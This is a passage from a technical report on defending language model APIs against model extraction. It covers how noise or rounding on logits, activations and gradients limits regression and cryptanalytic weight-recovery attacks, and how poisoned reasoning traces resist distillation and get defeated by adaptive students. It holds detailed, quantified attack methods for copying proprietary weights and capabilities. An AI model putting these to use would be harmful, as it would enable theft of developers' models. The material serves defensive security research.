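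If the server rounds the logits themselves, the errors arise after the multiplication, so they are no longer confined to $h$ directions. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this, but the threshold gives a rough answer if we treat rounding to steps of size $q$ as independent noise with standard deviation $0.29q$. Suppose typical logits have a size of 2, with $l$ and $h$ as in Llama-7B. A direction of average strength then has $a \approx 5.6$, and one a hundred times weaker has $a \approx 0.056$.

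| Step between released logits | Noise | Prompts to detect an average direction | Prompts to detect the weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | no more than without rounding | no more than without rounding |
| 1 | 0.29 | no more than without rounding | about 23 million |

Rounding the logits to one decimal place would thus protect nothing, while rounding them to whole numbers would hide the weak direction from most attackers but leave the average directions exposed (own calculation). Whole-number rounding would also typically make the ratio between two tokens' probabilities wrong by a factor of 1.5.

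Some services already round their logits for efficiency. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compute logits in BF16, a 16-bit format, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use 32 bits. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 0.125, and smaller logits have finer steps. The effect is close to the one in the first row of the table.

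Rounding can also leak information. Zhang and colleagues identified the number format from just 20 log-probabilities by searching for a constant that shifts them all onto values the format can represent. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) uses rounding in the logit-bias calculation to recover the constant that normally can't be determined from log-probabilities.

### Noise that depends on the prompt

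Boyle and colleagues tested several kinds of noise against attacks that try to find a model's hidden dimension. Adding the same offset to every answer fails because it changes the rank by at most one. Multiplying all the logits for a prompt by a random factor between 1 and 11 ruined the model's output but didn't slow the attack, because scaling a logit vector leaves it in the same $h$-dimensional subspace.

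Boyle and colleagues' most surprising failure was a defense meant to preserve text quality, which depends most on the ranking of the tokens. For each prompt, they drew Gaussian noise and sorted it to match the order of the logits, so the top token got the largest noise value and the bottom token the smallest. This guarantees that the ranking stays the same. But the order of the logits depends on the output matrix, and for Mistral-7B, the singular values of the sorted noise alone, without the logits, revealed the hidden dimension.

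Independent noise withstood the attack until the attacker averaged about 40 answers per prompt. Boyle and colleagues therefore have the server generate the noise from a seed determined by a secret key and the final activation vector, so the same vector always gets the same noise. They prefer this to seeding from the tokens, because an attacker could then send prompts that share a seed and receive the same offset. In their final version, the server applies softplus, a smooth function that rescales the logits nonlinearly without changing their order, before adding the seeded noise. They report that with Gaussian noise this version withstood every attack they considered and kept output quality high.

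This is the best published evidence that noise can hide the hidden dimension with tolerable drawbacks, but a persistent attacker can counter the noise by sending more prompts. Seeded noise differs from prompt to prompt, so the threshold above still applies to it. An attacker who knows the softplus function can also invert it, although this amplifies the noise on logits that softplus had squeezed together.

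As with other consistent noise, an attacker can get a new noise sample by altering the prompt slightly. With this scheme, even repeating the exact prompt might produce a new sample, because any change in the final activation completely changes the seed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports that OpenAI's service gave several different answers to the same query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. If such differences reach the final activation, each copy would produce its own noise, and an attacker could again average the noise away. A developer can reduce the problem by rounding the activation before computing the seed, but values close to a rounding boundary would still round differently on different copies.

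### A false hidden dimension

Carlini and colleagues also propose noise that imitates the model's structure. The developer adds extra columns to $W$, perpendicular to the real ones, and appends random Gaussian numbers to each final activation as the coefficients of those columns. The extra columns are small enough to barely affect the predictions but large enough to look real. In a demonstration, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

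Here the noise varies in only 256 directions, so the threshold for independent noise doesn't apply, and sending more prompts only makes the false dimensions clearer. The defence hides the model's width, which a competitor might use to estimate its total size, and affects users very little. But the 1,024 directions the attacker recovers include all the real ones, so the layer is still exposed, mixed with false directions.

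An attacker who suspects that false directions have been added can separate them from the real ones if the random numbers are fresh for each query. Subtracting two answers to the same prompt cancels the real signal and leaves only false directions. After 256 such differences, the attacker knows all the false directions and can subtract them from $Q$. Always giving the same prompt the same noise prevents this for exact repeats, but pairs of nearly identical prompts should still work approximately, because subtracting their answers cancels most of the real signal without canceling the noise.

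Faulty outputs may have accidentally inflated the dimension measured in Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which was independent of Carlini and colleagues' work. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs accounted for the rest, since each corrupted vector can add a dimension. About 500 faulty outputs would be enough. A developer could corrupt a few outputs on purpose, but an attacker can compare each vector with the others and discard those that don't fit.

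### What the attacker has gained

One layer is not the model. Llama-7B's output matrix has 131 million entries, about 2% of its weights (own calculation). Carlini and colleagues write that they see no obvious way to extend their attack beyond this layer, because the rest of the network is nonlinear, and no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Finlayson and colleagues likewise argue that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. (Training a copy on the logits is a separate and probably more serious threat.)

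Finlayson and colleagues see the leak partly as a public benefit. The $h$ directions identify a model, so customers can use them to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model it serves. Their 2025 paper describes a second signature that is harder to fake. Most language models normalize the final activation to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipse in $h$ dimensions. Anyone who knows the ellipse can test whether a set of log-probabilities came from that model.

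An attacker who found the ellipse would also learn more about $W$, with only a rotation left unknown instead of an arbitrary linear transformation. But finding it takes about $h^2/2$ outputs, or 8.4 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of $h$. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries alone would cost over \$150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years. They did recover the ellipse of a model with 1 million weights. Even there, a small constant that keeps the normalization from dividing by zero moved the outputs slightly off the ellipse and sometimes made the standard fitting method fail. Adding noise would make the ellipse harder to steal, but changing the outputs also erases the signature, so customers would lose a way to check what they are being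 served.

These limits assume that the attacker sees only logits. If the server also releases the final activations, as a researcher might reasonably request, the attacker knows both $Q$ and $H$ in $Q = WH$. With exact values, $h$ prompts with linearly independent activations determine $W$ itself, with no unknown transformation left over. If the logits carry independent noise, the attacker can still recover $W$ by regression, without having to cross a threshold first.

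## Recovering weights from noisy activations and gradients

Internal access exposes every layer in the same way that the final activations expose the last one. A transformer consists largely of linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. If a server releases both $x$ and $y$ without noise, an attacker can solve for $W$ from as few as $d$ tokens, where $d$ is the dimension of $x$, and can use the same prompts for all layers at once.

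Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered the inner layers of two small language models by solving linear equations. They attacked a kind of encrypted inference in which the server hides its weights and the client hides its prompt. Encrypting the nonlinear steps is slow, so some systems show the client the activations and let it compute those steps unencrypted. The server shuffles the coordinates of each vector to protect the weights. Li and colleagues undid the shuffling by sending the same prompt many times. The encryption's rounding adds random errors of only about $2^{-18}$, so the repeated vectors contain almost the same values, and the attacker can match their coordinates by value before solving the equations. The recovered weights have their rows and columns in a different order, which doesn't change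 what the network computes.

Recovering the weights took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of under one dollar per model. Most of the recovered weights differed from the originals by between 0.0001 and 0.01. The tiny rounding errors helped the attacker, because identical vectors would have given no new equations. Noise that a developer adds for protection would be far larger than these errors.

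### Noise on the outputs

Suppose the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of $y$. The attacker collects $N$ tokens, with the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the noisy outputs as the columns of $Y$, and looks for the weights whose predictions have the smallest total squared error. This least-squares estimate is

$$\hat W = YX^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}.$$

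If the $d$ input coordinates are independent with variance 1, and a typical output has size 1, each row of $W$ has length 1. Each estimated weight then has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, and a row of $d$ weights has a relative error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and noise as strong as the signal, the error is 6.4% after a million tokens (a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each) and 0.64% after 100 million. All figures in this subsection and the next are this report's own calculations. Rounding normally distributed weights to 4 bits, with evenly spaced levels out to four standard deviations, causes an error of about 14%, and rounding them to 8 bits causes 0.9%. Language models generally still work well after such rounding, so a copy with a 6.4% error may also work well.

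A token limit strict enough to prevent weight recovery would hinder research that needs many activations, such as training a sparse autoencoder. If a developer released a billion pairs of a layer's input and output activation vectors for that purpose, with noise only on the outputs, the recipient could estimate the layer's weights to within 0.2%.

The developer would need noise of about 16 times the signal to keep the error at 100% after a million tokens. The information bound for a single matrix of this size gave a noise level of 33, only about twice the level needed against this simple attack.

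Adding the same noise each time a prompt is repeated doesn't help, because the attacker never has to repeat a prompt. Rounding helps little. If the server released only the sign of each output, and the inputs were exact and normally distributed, the same regression would recover the direction of each row of $W$, but not its length. The error would be about 4.8% after a million tokens, which is less than with noise as strong as the signal.

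An error that is a fixed function of the input would not average out. If the server adds $Ex$ to each output, for some fixed matrix $E$, the attacker recovers $W + E$ instead of $W$, however many tokens they use. But the copied layer is no less accurate than the outputs that the researcher receives.

### Noise on the inputs

A server that perturbs its activations would perturb the inputs to a layer as well, since they are activations too. Suppose the attacker sees $\tilde x = x + u$, where each coordinate of $u$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. Ordinary least squares then underestimates the weights, because part of the variation in $\tilde x$ has no effect on $y$. Along a direction in which the true input has standard deviation $s$, the estimate shrinks by a factor of

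$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}.$$

With $s = \tau = 1$, the estimated weights are half their true size, however many tokens the attacker collects.

An attacker who knows $\tau$ can remove this bias. The noise adds about $N\tau^2$ to each diagonal entry of $\tilde X\tilde X^{\mathsf T}$, so the attacker subtracts it before inverting the matrix:

$$\hat W = Y\tilde X^{\mathsf T}\left(\tilde X\tilde X^{\mathsf T} - N\tau^2 I\right)^{-1}.$$

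Keeping $\tau$ secret would be difficult. Researchers need to know it to interpret their results. If the noise is fresh, anyone can measure it by sending a prompt twice, because the difference between the two answers has variance $2\tau^2$. The attacker can also do without $\tau$ by using two noisy copies of the inputs, $\tilde X_1$ and $\tilde X_2$, and computing $Y\tilde X_2^{\mathsf T}(\tilde X_1\tilde X_2^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$. The noise in the two copies is independent, so it adds no bias. With consistent noise, the attacker can estimate $\tau$ from the directions in which the activations vary least, where nearly all of the measured variance is noise.

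The correction makes the estimate less precise. If $\sigma = \tau = 1$, the relative error doubles, so the attacker needs four times as many tokens to reach the same precision.

| Tokens | Error with noise on outputs only | Error with noise on inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 100 million | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.20% | 0.40% |

### Weak directions and nonlinear blocks

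These figures are for activations that vary equally in all directions. If the inputs have standard deviation $s$ in some direction, noise on the outputs causes a relative error of $\sigma\sqrt{d/N}/s$ in the weights along it. For $s = 0.01$ and a million tokens, the error is more than six times the size of the weights (own calculation). Li and colleagues had this problem even with tiny errors, because their repeated prompts gave almost identical vectors. They had to discard the weakest directions, and found that keeping too many made the recovered weights worse.

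Noise on the inputs hides weak directions much better than noise on the outputs. For $s = 0.1$, noise on the outputs alone causes an error of 64% after a million tokens. With noise of the same size on the inputs too, the error is over nine times the size of the weights, and the attacker needs about 200 times as many tokens to reduce it to 64% (own calculation, for large $N$).

This protects the weights more than the layer's behaviour. With noise on the outputs only, the copied layer's outputs on ordinary text are within about 6.4% of the original's after a million tokens, however unevenly the inputs vary. The copied weights are badly wrong where the inputs hardly vary, so the errors have little effect on ordinary text. The errors matter on unusual inputs, but an attacker can look for prompts that produce such inputs and include them in the regression.

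Which activations the server releases may matter more than the noise. Many researchers study the residual stream, the running total that each block of a transformer reads from and adds its output to. A typical feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If the server releases only the residual stream before and after the block, the attacker can't recover the two matrices by linear regression, because the values in between are hidden. If the server also releases the vectors before and after the nonlinear function, the attacker can estimate each matrix with a separate linear regression.

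An attacker without those vectors could train a copy of the whole block. If the block's middle layer is four times as wide as its input, the attacker would need about eight times as many tokens as for one square matrix, even if training found the best fit, which nobody can guarantee. The server's noise would also be large relative to what the attacker wants to measure. If the block adds a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream and the noise is as strong as the stream, subtracting the noisy stream before the block from the noisy stream after it leaves noise about 14 times as strong as the block's output. That multiplies the number of tokens needed by another factor of 200 (own calculation).

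*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover such blocks when their outputs are exact enough. Many modern language models use these gated blocks, which multiply two linear projections of the input together. The attacker chooses input vectors, sees the block's outputs, and estimates the block's curvature from the differences between outputs at nearby inputs. On six layers of a Qwen model running at high precision, over all 1,024 input coordinates and 128 of the outputs, the copies had median errors below 0.001%. When the blocks ran in ordinary number formats, the median errors were between 0.3 and 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight.

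Shi and Fu's attacker must be able to insert chosen vectors into the middle of the network as well as read activations. A developer might allow this, since some interpretability research involves editing activations. The method is also very sensitive to noise because it estimates each curvature from four outputs at steps of about 0.003, which multiplies independent noise on the outputs by about 56,000 (own calculation).

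An attacker can reduce sensitivity to noise by taking larger steps. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), rounding a feed-forward block's outputs to four decimal places reduced a score for the recovered weight directions to 0.33, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 had nearly the same effect. Increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.30 raised the score under rounding to 0.92. The larger step reduces the effect of the same output error by a factor of 900 (own calculation), but makes the curvature measurement less local. The test covered a single block and used very little noise.

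### Gradients

Gradients pass through a linear layer in reverse. If $g_y$ is the gradient of some chosen result with respect to the layer's output, and $g_x$ the gradient with respect to its input, then

$$g_x = W^{\mathsf T}g_y.$$

An attacker who sees both can recover $W$ by the same regression, with the same corrections for noise. A researcher can also request the gradients of many different logits on one prompt, so a limit on the number of prompts restricts gradients less than activations.

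Gradients with respect to the weights can also reveal a layer's input. For a prompt of one token, this gradient is the matrix $g_y x^{\mathsf T}$. It doesn't contain the weights, but every row is a scaled copy of the input $x$, so an attacker can combine the rows to remove noise. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, if the noise is as large as a typical entry of the matrix, a single answer gives the direction of $x$ to within about 1.6% (own calculation). A developer that adds noise to its activations could therefore still reveal them with little noise through its weight gradients.

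Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, study attackers who see only gradients with respect to the model's input, along with its outputs. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, one such gradient is the whole weight vector $w$. Their main result concerns networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

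$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x, 0), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,A_i \cdot x > 0} w_i A_i.$$

The gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units. It stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps by exactly that unit's $w_iA_i$. The attack uses these jumps:

1. The attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs.
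2. They compare gradients at points along the line and keep halving an interval in which the gradient changes, until it most likely contains only one boundary.
3. They subtract the gradient on one side of the boundary from the gradient on the other, which gives one unit's weights up to sign.
4. They repeat this for all $h$ units, then find the signs by solving linear equations from the model's outputs.

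Milli and colleagues prove that on the order of $h \log h$ queries are enough, however many inputs the network has. An attacker without gradients has to estimate them from outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of inputs.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For two deeper image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. Using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at several randomly altered versions of an input, made practically no difference. SmoothGrad randomizes the inputs rather than the returned gradients, so this result doesn't test noise as a defence. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear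 whether differential privacy could prevent this kind of reconstruction.

Noise on the gradients would disrupt the search for jumps. In a network with 784 inputs and 512 hidden units of equal strength, where half the units are active at a time and the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, each active unit contributes a vector a sixteenth as long as the whole gradient. If the noise vector is as long as the gradient, the attacker has to average about 51,000 answers on each side of a boundary to measure one unit to within 10%, or about 52 million answers in total for the whole network (the figures in this paragraph and the next are this report's own calculations).

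The attacker can do much better with regression. Once they know roughly where the boundaries are, they can tell which units are active for almost any input. Each gradient is a linear function of these on and off states, so the attacker can fit all 512 units together. This takes about 100,000 noisy gradients at different inputs to reach the same 10% precision, plus the queries needed to find the boundaries. Noise that defeats the published algorithm by a factor of thousands therefore protects the weights much less than that factor suggests.

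### What rounding stops and what it slows

Attacks that use only a model's outputs must measure its gradients indirectly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov do this for deeper ReLU networks by comparing outputs at neighbouring inputs. They find places where the slope changes, recover the first layer's weights from those changes, and use that layer to calculate the inputs to the next. The method needs precise outputs because it divides very small output differences by very small steps, and errors in early layers affect later ones. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the original attack's computing time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the computing time to polynomial and demonstrated the method on an image classifier with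 about 1.2 million parameters.

Rounding the outputs makes slopes measured over very small steps unreliable, but an attacker can take larger steps. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so a longer interval within such a region adds no error. If the server rounds to four decimals, a slope measured over a distance of 0.000001 can be wrong by up to 100, while over a distance of 0.1 it is wrong by at most 0.001 (own calculation). *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and colleagues found that rounding disrupts the original attack, but that an attack using longer intervals still recovers the models.

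Rounding gave more protection to some of the simpler models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. For one family of classifiers, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it was still far more effective than an attack using only labels. For some decision trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack.

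Attackers have recovered weights even from labels, which are the coarsest possible rounding of a model's output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first such attack, which took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports recovering nearly a million parameters from a classifier with 832 neurons. Labels suffice because the attacker can choose inputs precisely. By halving an interval 40 times, the attacker can locate the decision boundary on a line to about a trillionth of the starting distance, and can then use bends in the boundary to find where hidden units switch on or off.

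Later work showed that these attacks are harder than they first seemed. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some neurons are almost always active, and that observing them switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the earlier experiments on trained models read internal states for one step, which a real attacker couldn't do. They describe their own attack as the first to work from start to finish on trained deep networks using only labels. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to send any input, and query a model that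 ran at high precision.

Random errors interfere with such a search in a way that rounding doesn't, because one wrong label can send it into the wrong half. If the server flips 10% of labels with fresh noise, the attacker can repeat each query 13 times and take the majority label. This takes 13 times as many queries, but gets all 40 steps right more than 99% of the time (own calculation). Consistent noise makes repeating a query useless, at least for identical inputs.

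### The missing test on transformers

Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why attacks on ReLU networks don't scale to commercial language models. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount. They also use other activation functions, contain attention and normalization, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

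Access to activations removes most of these obstacles. A regression on one linear layer doesn't require tiny changes to the input, and it works regardless of the attention or normalization around the layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a way to recover attention parameters in a simplified setting, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) addresses the case of several heads. Limited precision is therefore one of the few obstacles left when internals are exposed, and the developer would be relying on noise to strengthen it.

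Apparently no one has published a test of whether an attacker can recover a transformer's inner layers from activations or gradients when the noise is about as large as the signal. Li and colleagues had only tiny rounding errors, and the experiments on feed-forward blocks used small perturbations and tested blocks in isolation. The regression formula is standard statistics, but it treats each layer separately, so it doesn't show how errors in dozens of layers would combine.

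Li and colleagues' results suggest that small errors in rebuilt weights add up but are easy to repair. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.1 and the copy had 47.9, a large increase for such small differences in the weights. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy's perplexity fell to 21.2. For Pythia-70m, perplexity was 31.8 for the original, 44.5 for the copy and 32.4 after further training. A test of noise as a defence would therefore have to measure the copy after the attacker has repaired it, because weights too inaccurate to use directly may still save the attacker most of the cost of training a model from scratch.

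## Copying capabilities from degraded outputs

A competitor can distil a model's abilities from its answers without recovering any weights. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the competitor can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

The student can tolerate errors because of how training works. At each position in a text, let $y_j$ be the teacher's probability for token $j$ and $p_j$ the student's. Distillation usually minimizes the cross-entropy between the two. If the server adds an error $e_j$ to each probability, and the errors average to zero for every prompt, the expected loss is

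$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j (y_j + e_j)\log p_j\Big] = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j.$$

The errors drop out, so the student that minimizes this loss is the same as without noise. The noise does make each training step less accurate, and the attacker compensates by collecting more answers. (It also helps to use each answer only a few times, since a large network can memorize the errors.)

A student model often doesn't need the exact average of the noisy outputs. Suppose a classifier with ten classes returns a random wrong label 80% of the time. It returns the true label 20% of the time and each wrong label about 9% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies and picks the most common label is always right (own calculation). This helps explain how the copy that Zhu and colleagues trained on private answers became more accurate than those answers. Errors do lasting harm when they push the copy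 in the same direction on similar prompts, as prediction poisoning tries to do.

### From full logits to plain text

A service that returns ordinary text already releases a very noisy version of its probabilities. Each token is a random draw from the probabilities $y$. If the draw is written as a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, its expected value is exactly $y$. Student models learn from text despite this sampling noise, so it is a useful baseline for judging noise added to logits.

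Take a position where the teacher gives one token a probability of $p = 0.9$ and another the remaining 0.1. The student has to learn the log-odds, which is the difference between the two logits. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a quantity. A sampled token carries $p(1-p)$ units of it about the log-odds, and a pair of logits with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ carries $1/(2\sigma^2)$. One noisy answer is therefore worth

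$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2 p(1-p)}$$

sampled tokens. The table gives some examples (own calculation, treating rounding as independent noise).

| Change to the logits | Typical error per logit | Sampled tokens with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.029 | about 6,700 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.1 | about 560 |
| Rounding to whole numbers | 0.29 | about 67 |
| Noise of 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
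| Noise of 2.4 | 2.4 | about 1 |

The student would still learn far more per position from logits rounded to whole numbers than from text. The developer would need to add noise of about 2.4 to make the logits as uninformative as text. Noise that large typically makes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities wrong by a factor of 30, so an honest researcher could do very little with the logits. The competitor would still have the text, so noise on logits can remove at most the advantage of logits over text.

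An attacker who converts noisy logits into probabilities introduces a bias, because the conversion isn't linear. If the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 1, a probability of 88% for one of two tokens becomes about 82% on average (own calculation). A student trained on these probabilities is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order. The attacker can avoid this bias by training the student to match the logits directly, with a squared-error loss.

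Top probabilities contain almost as much information as full logits. If a server returns the 20 most likely tokens and they cover 98% of the probability, the student only has to guess how the remaining 2% is divided among the other tokens. Labels lose more information, because a server that always returns the most likely token makes a 60% probability look like certainty, and averaging repeated responses can't recover the 60%. But for a skill with right and wrong answers, the student needs the most likely token, so this loss may not matter much.

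Logits can also be used to train a student on answers it writes itself. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) describes a method in which the student learns from the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, and finds that feedback at every token makes training much more efficient. An interface that returns logits for any prompt would supply this feedback, and independent noise in the feedback would largely average out over many answers.

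The measurements of random noise in the earlier sections come from classifiers. For language models, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests a designed change to the logits, which uses a learned matrix to suppress information that helps a student model. Under one distillation method, this defence reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 11.98%.

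That student also trained on the correct answers, which the defence didn't touch, so the altered logits had to counteract good data, which makes the result more impressive. But an attacker who has correct answers can train one student with the logits and one without, then keep the better one, so the defence can at most make the logits worthless. If the matrix is the same for every prompt and has an inverse, an attacker who obtains a few clean answers might also learn to undo it.

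### Activations as training targets

Developers who compress their own models often train the student to reproduce the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. The two networks need not have the same width. If $h_t(x)$ is the teacher's activation vector for a prompt $x$ and $h_s(x)$ is the student's, the student learns a matrix $A$ that maps one to the other. With independent noise $e$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of the teacher's $d$ coordinates, the expected loss is

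$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A h_s(x) - h_t(x) - e\rVert^2 = \lVert A h_s(x) - h_t(x)\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2.$$

The last term is the same for every student, so again the noise doesn't change which student is best.

The number of answers needed to average out the noise is easiest to estimate for $A$ alone, with the student's earlier layers held fixed. Suppose the student has 2,048 features at some layer and the noise is as strong as the signal. After a million tokens, the noise causes an error in the student's predictions of about 4.5% of a typical activation (own calculation). Learning the earlier layers takes more data, but all 4,096 of the teacher's coordinates provide a training signal for them at once.

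Activations can also convey much more per token than text. With noise as strong as the signal, a vector of 4,096 coordinates can carry up to 2,048 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 (own calculation). These limits don't measure how much a student would gain from activations, because much of what an activation contains may concern details of the teacher's computation that don't help a student with a different design.

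Rounding would hardly help the developer here. If a typical activation has a size of 1, even rounding to 16 levels causes a much smaller error than the noise in the example above.

A competitor with access to activations would probably use them as extra training targets alongside the model's text, on prompts that exercise the skill it wants to copy. If the developer adds noise to the activations but returns clean text, the competitor can still train on the text.

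### Poisoning the text itself

The server has to change which tokens it writes to degrade what a student learns from its text. Many recent attempts concern reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) chooses tokens that are fairly likely under the teacher model but make a student trained on them perform worse.

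The server doesn't know the attacker's student, so it uses a proxy student with weights $\theta$:

1. The developer picks tasks on which students should fail, and computes the gradient $g$ of the proxy's loss on them. A step along $g$ is the change in weights that makes the proxy worse fastest.
2. The developer makes a second copy of the proxy, with its weights moved a small distance $\eta$ along $g$.
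3. For each new token, the server runs the teacher and both proxies. It gives every candidate token $v$ the score

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log s(v;\theta + \eta g) - \log s(v;\theta)}{\eta},$$

where $s$ is the proxy's probability for that token. The score is positive if the worsened proxy finds the token more likely than the original proxy does.

4. The server adds $\lambda\Delta(v)$ to the teacher's log-probability for $v$ and draws a token from the resulting distribution. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger poisoning.

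The score works because training on a token moves a student's weights along the gradient of that token's log-probability. To first order, the effect on the proxy's loss is the inner product of this gradient with $g$, which for small $\eta$ is $\Delta(v)$. Gradient redirection used the same inner product for classifiers. For text, the two copies of the proxy reduce the computation needed, because two runs score every token in the vocabulary without computing a separate gradient for each.

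Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the adjustment raises the second token's log-odds by 1. The server then writes the second token 64% of the time. If the second token had started at 0.1%, the same adjustment would raise it only to about 0.3% (own calculation). The poisoning therefore changes the output mostly where the teacher gives several continuations similar probabilities.

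Savani and colleagues report that the poisoned traces become much less useful for distillation while the teacher keeps its performance. But a teacher can reach the right answer through unreadable text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that antidistillation sampling can produce incoherent traces or mix languages, and argues that measuring the teacher's accuracy isn't enough. It proposes a variant meant to keep the reasoning fluent. A garbled trace may be acceptable to a user who pays for final answers, but it is a problem for a researcher who uses the traces to study how the model reasons.

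Another approach is to let the model reason normally and rewrite the trace before the user sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares several rewriting methods. Replacing 30 tokens per trace, chosen using gradients, had only a limited effect. The most effective rewrites lowered the accuracy of a student trained on them to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with up to ten options per question, which is close to random guessing.

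Such a large effect means that the student learned something harmful from the traces, since a student that had not been trained on them would normally do better than chance. A competitor who tests the student after a small training run would notice this, and could remove the altered passages if they can recognize them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore models the contest as a game in which the attacker looks for signs of poisoning. Its method alters only a few influential parts of each trace so that the rest stays coherent. This makes the poisoning harder to detect but leaves more of the original reasoning intact.

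### Students that adapt

A poisoned trace still usually ends in a correct answer, because the service would be useless otherwise. An attacker can therefore discard the trace and train a student model on only the question and answer. Poisoning the trace can't reduce what the student learns from these. The attacker can also rewrite the traces with their own model, or keep only the traces that improve a small student model used for testing.

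How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on whether researchers test it against a student that adapts to it or a passive one that trains on whatever it receives. On school and competition mathematics, students that adapt to the best current defences recover substantially more capability than passive students do. Defences that require more compute also lose much of their apparent lead over those that require less when the student adapts.

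Attackers can also repair a student with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many problems and receives a reward for each correct solution. This requires problems with checkable answers but no further help from the teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail after this extra training.

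Its experiments on antidistillation sampling used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters to write solutions to mathematics problems, without poisoning and with poisoning at three strengths ($\lambda$ between 0.0316 and 0.18). A student with 0.5 billion parameters trained on these solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The proxy, with 3 billion parameters, was larger than both the teacher and the student.

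Reinforcement learning probably repairs the student because the reward depends on the result. If poisoned traces have taught the student a habit that leads to wrong answers, attempts without that habit earn more reward. A student that never solves a problem gets no useful signal from it, so poisoning could still work if it left the student unable to solve the tasks that matter. The tests used small models, and it is uncertain how well the result carries over to a frontier model's hardest skills, where correct attempts are rare and checking them takes a lot of work.

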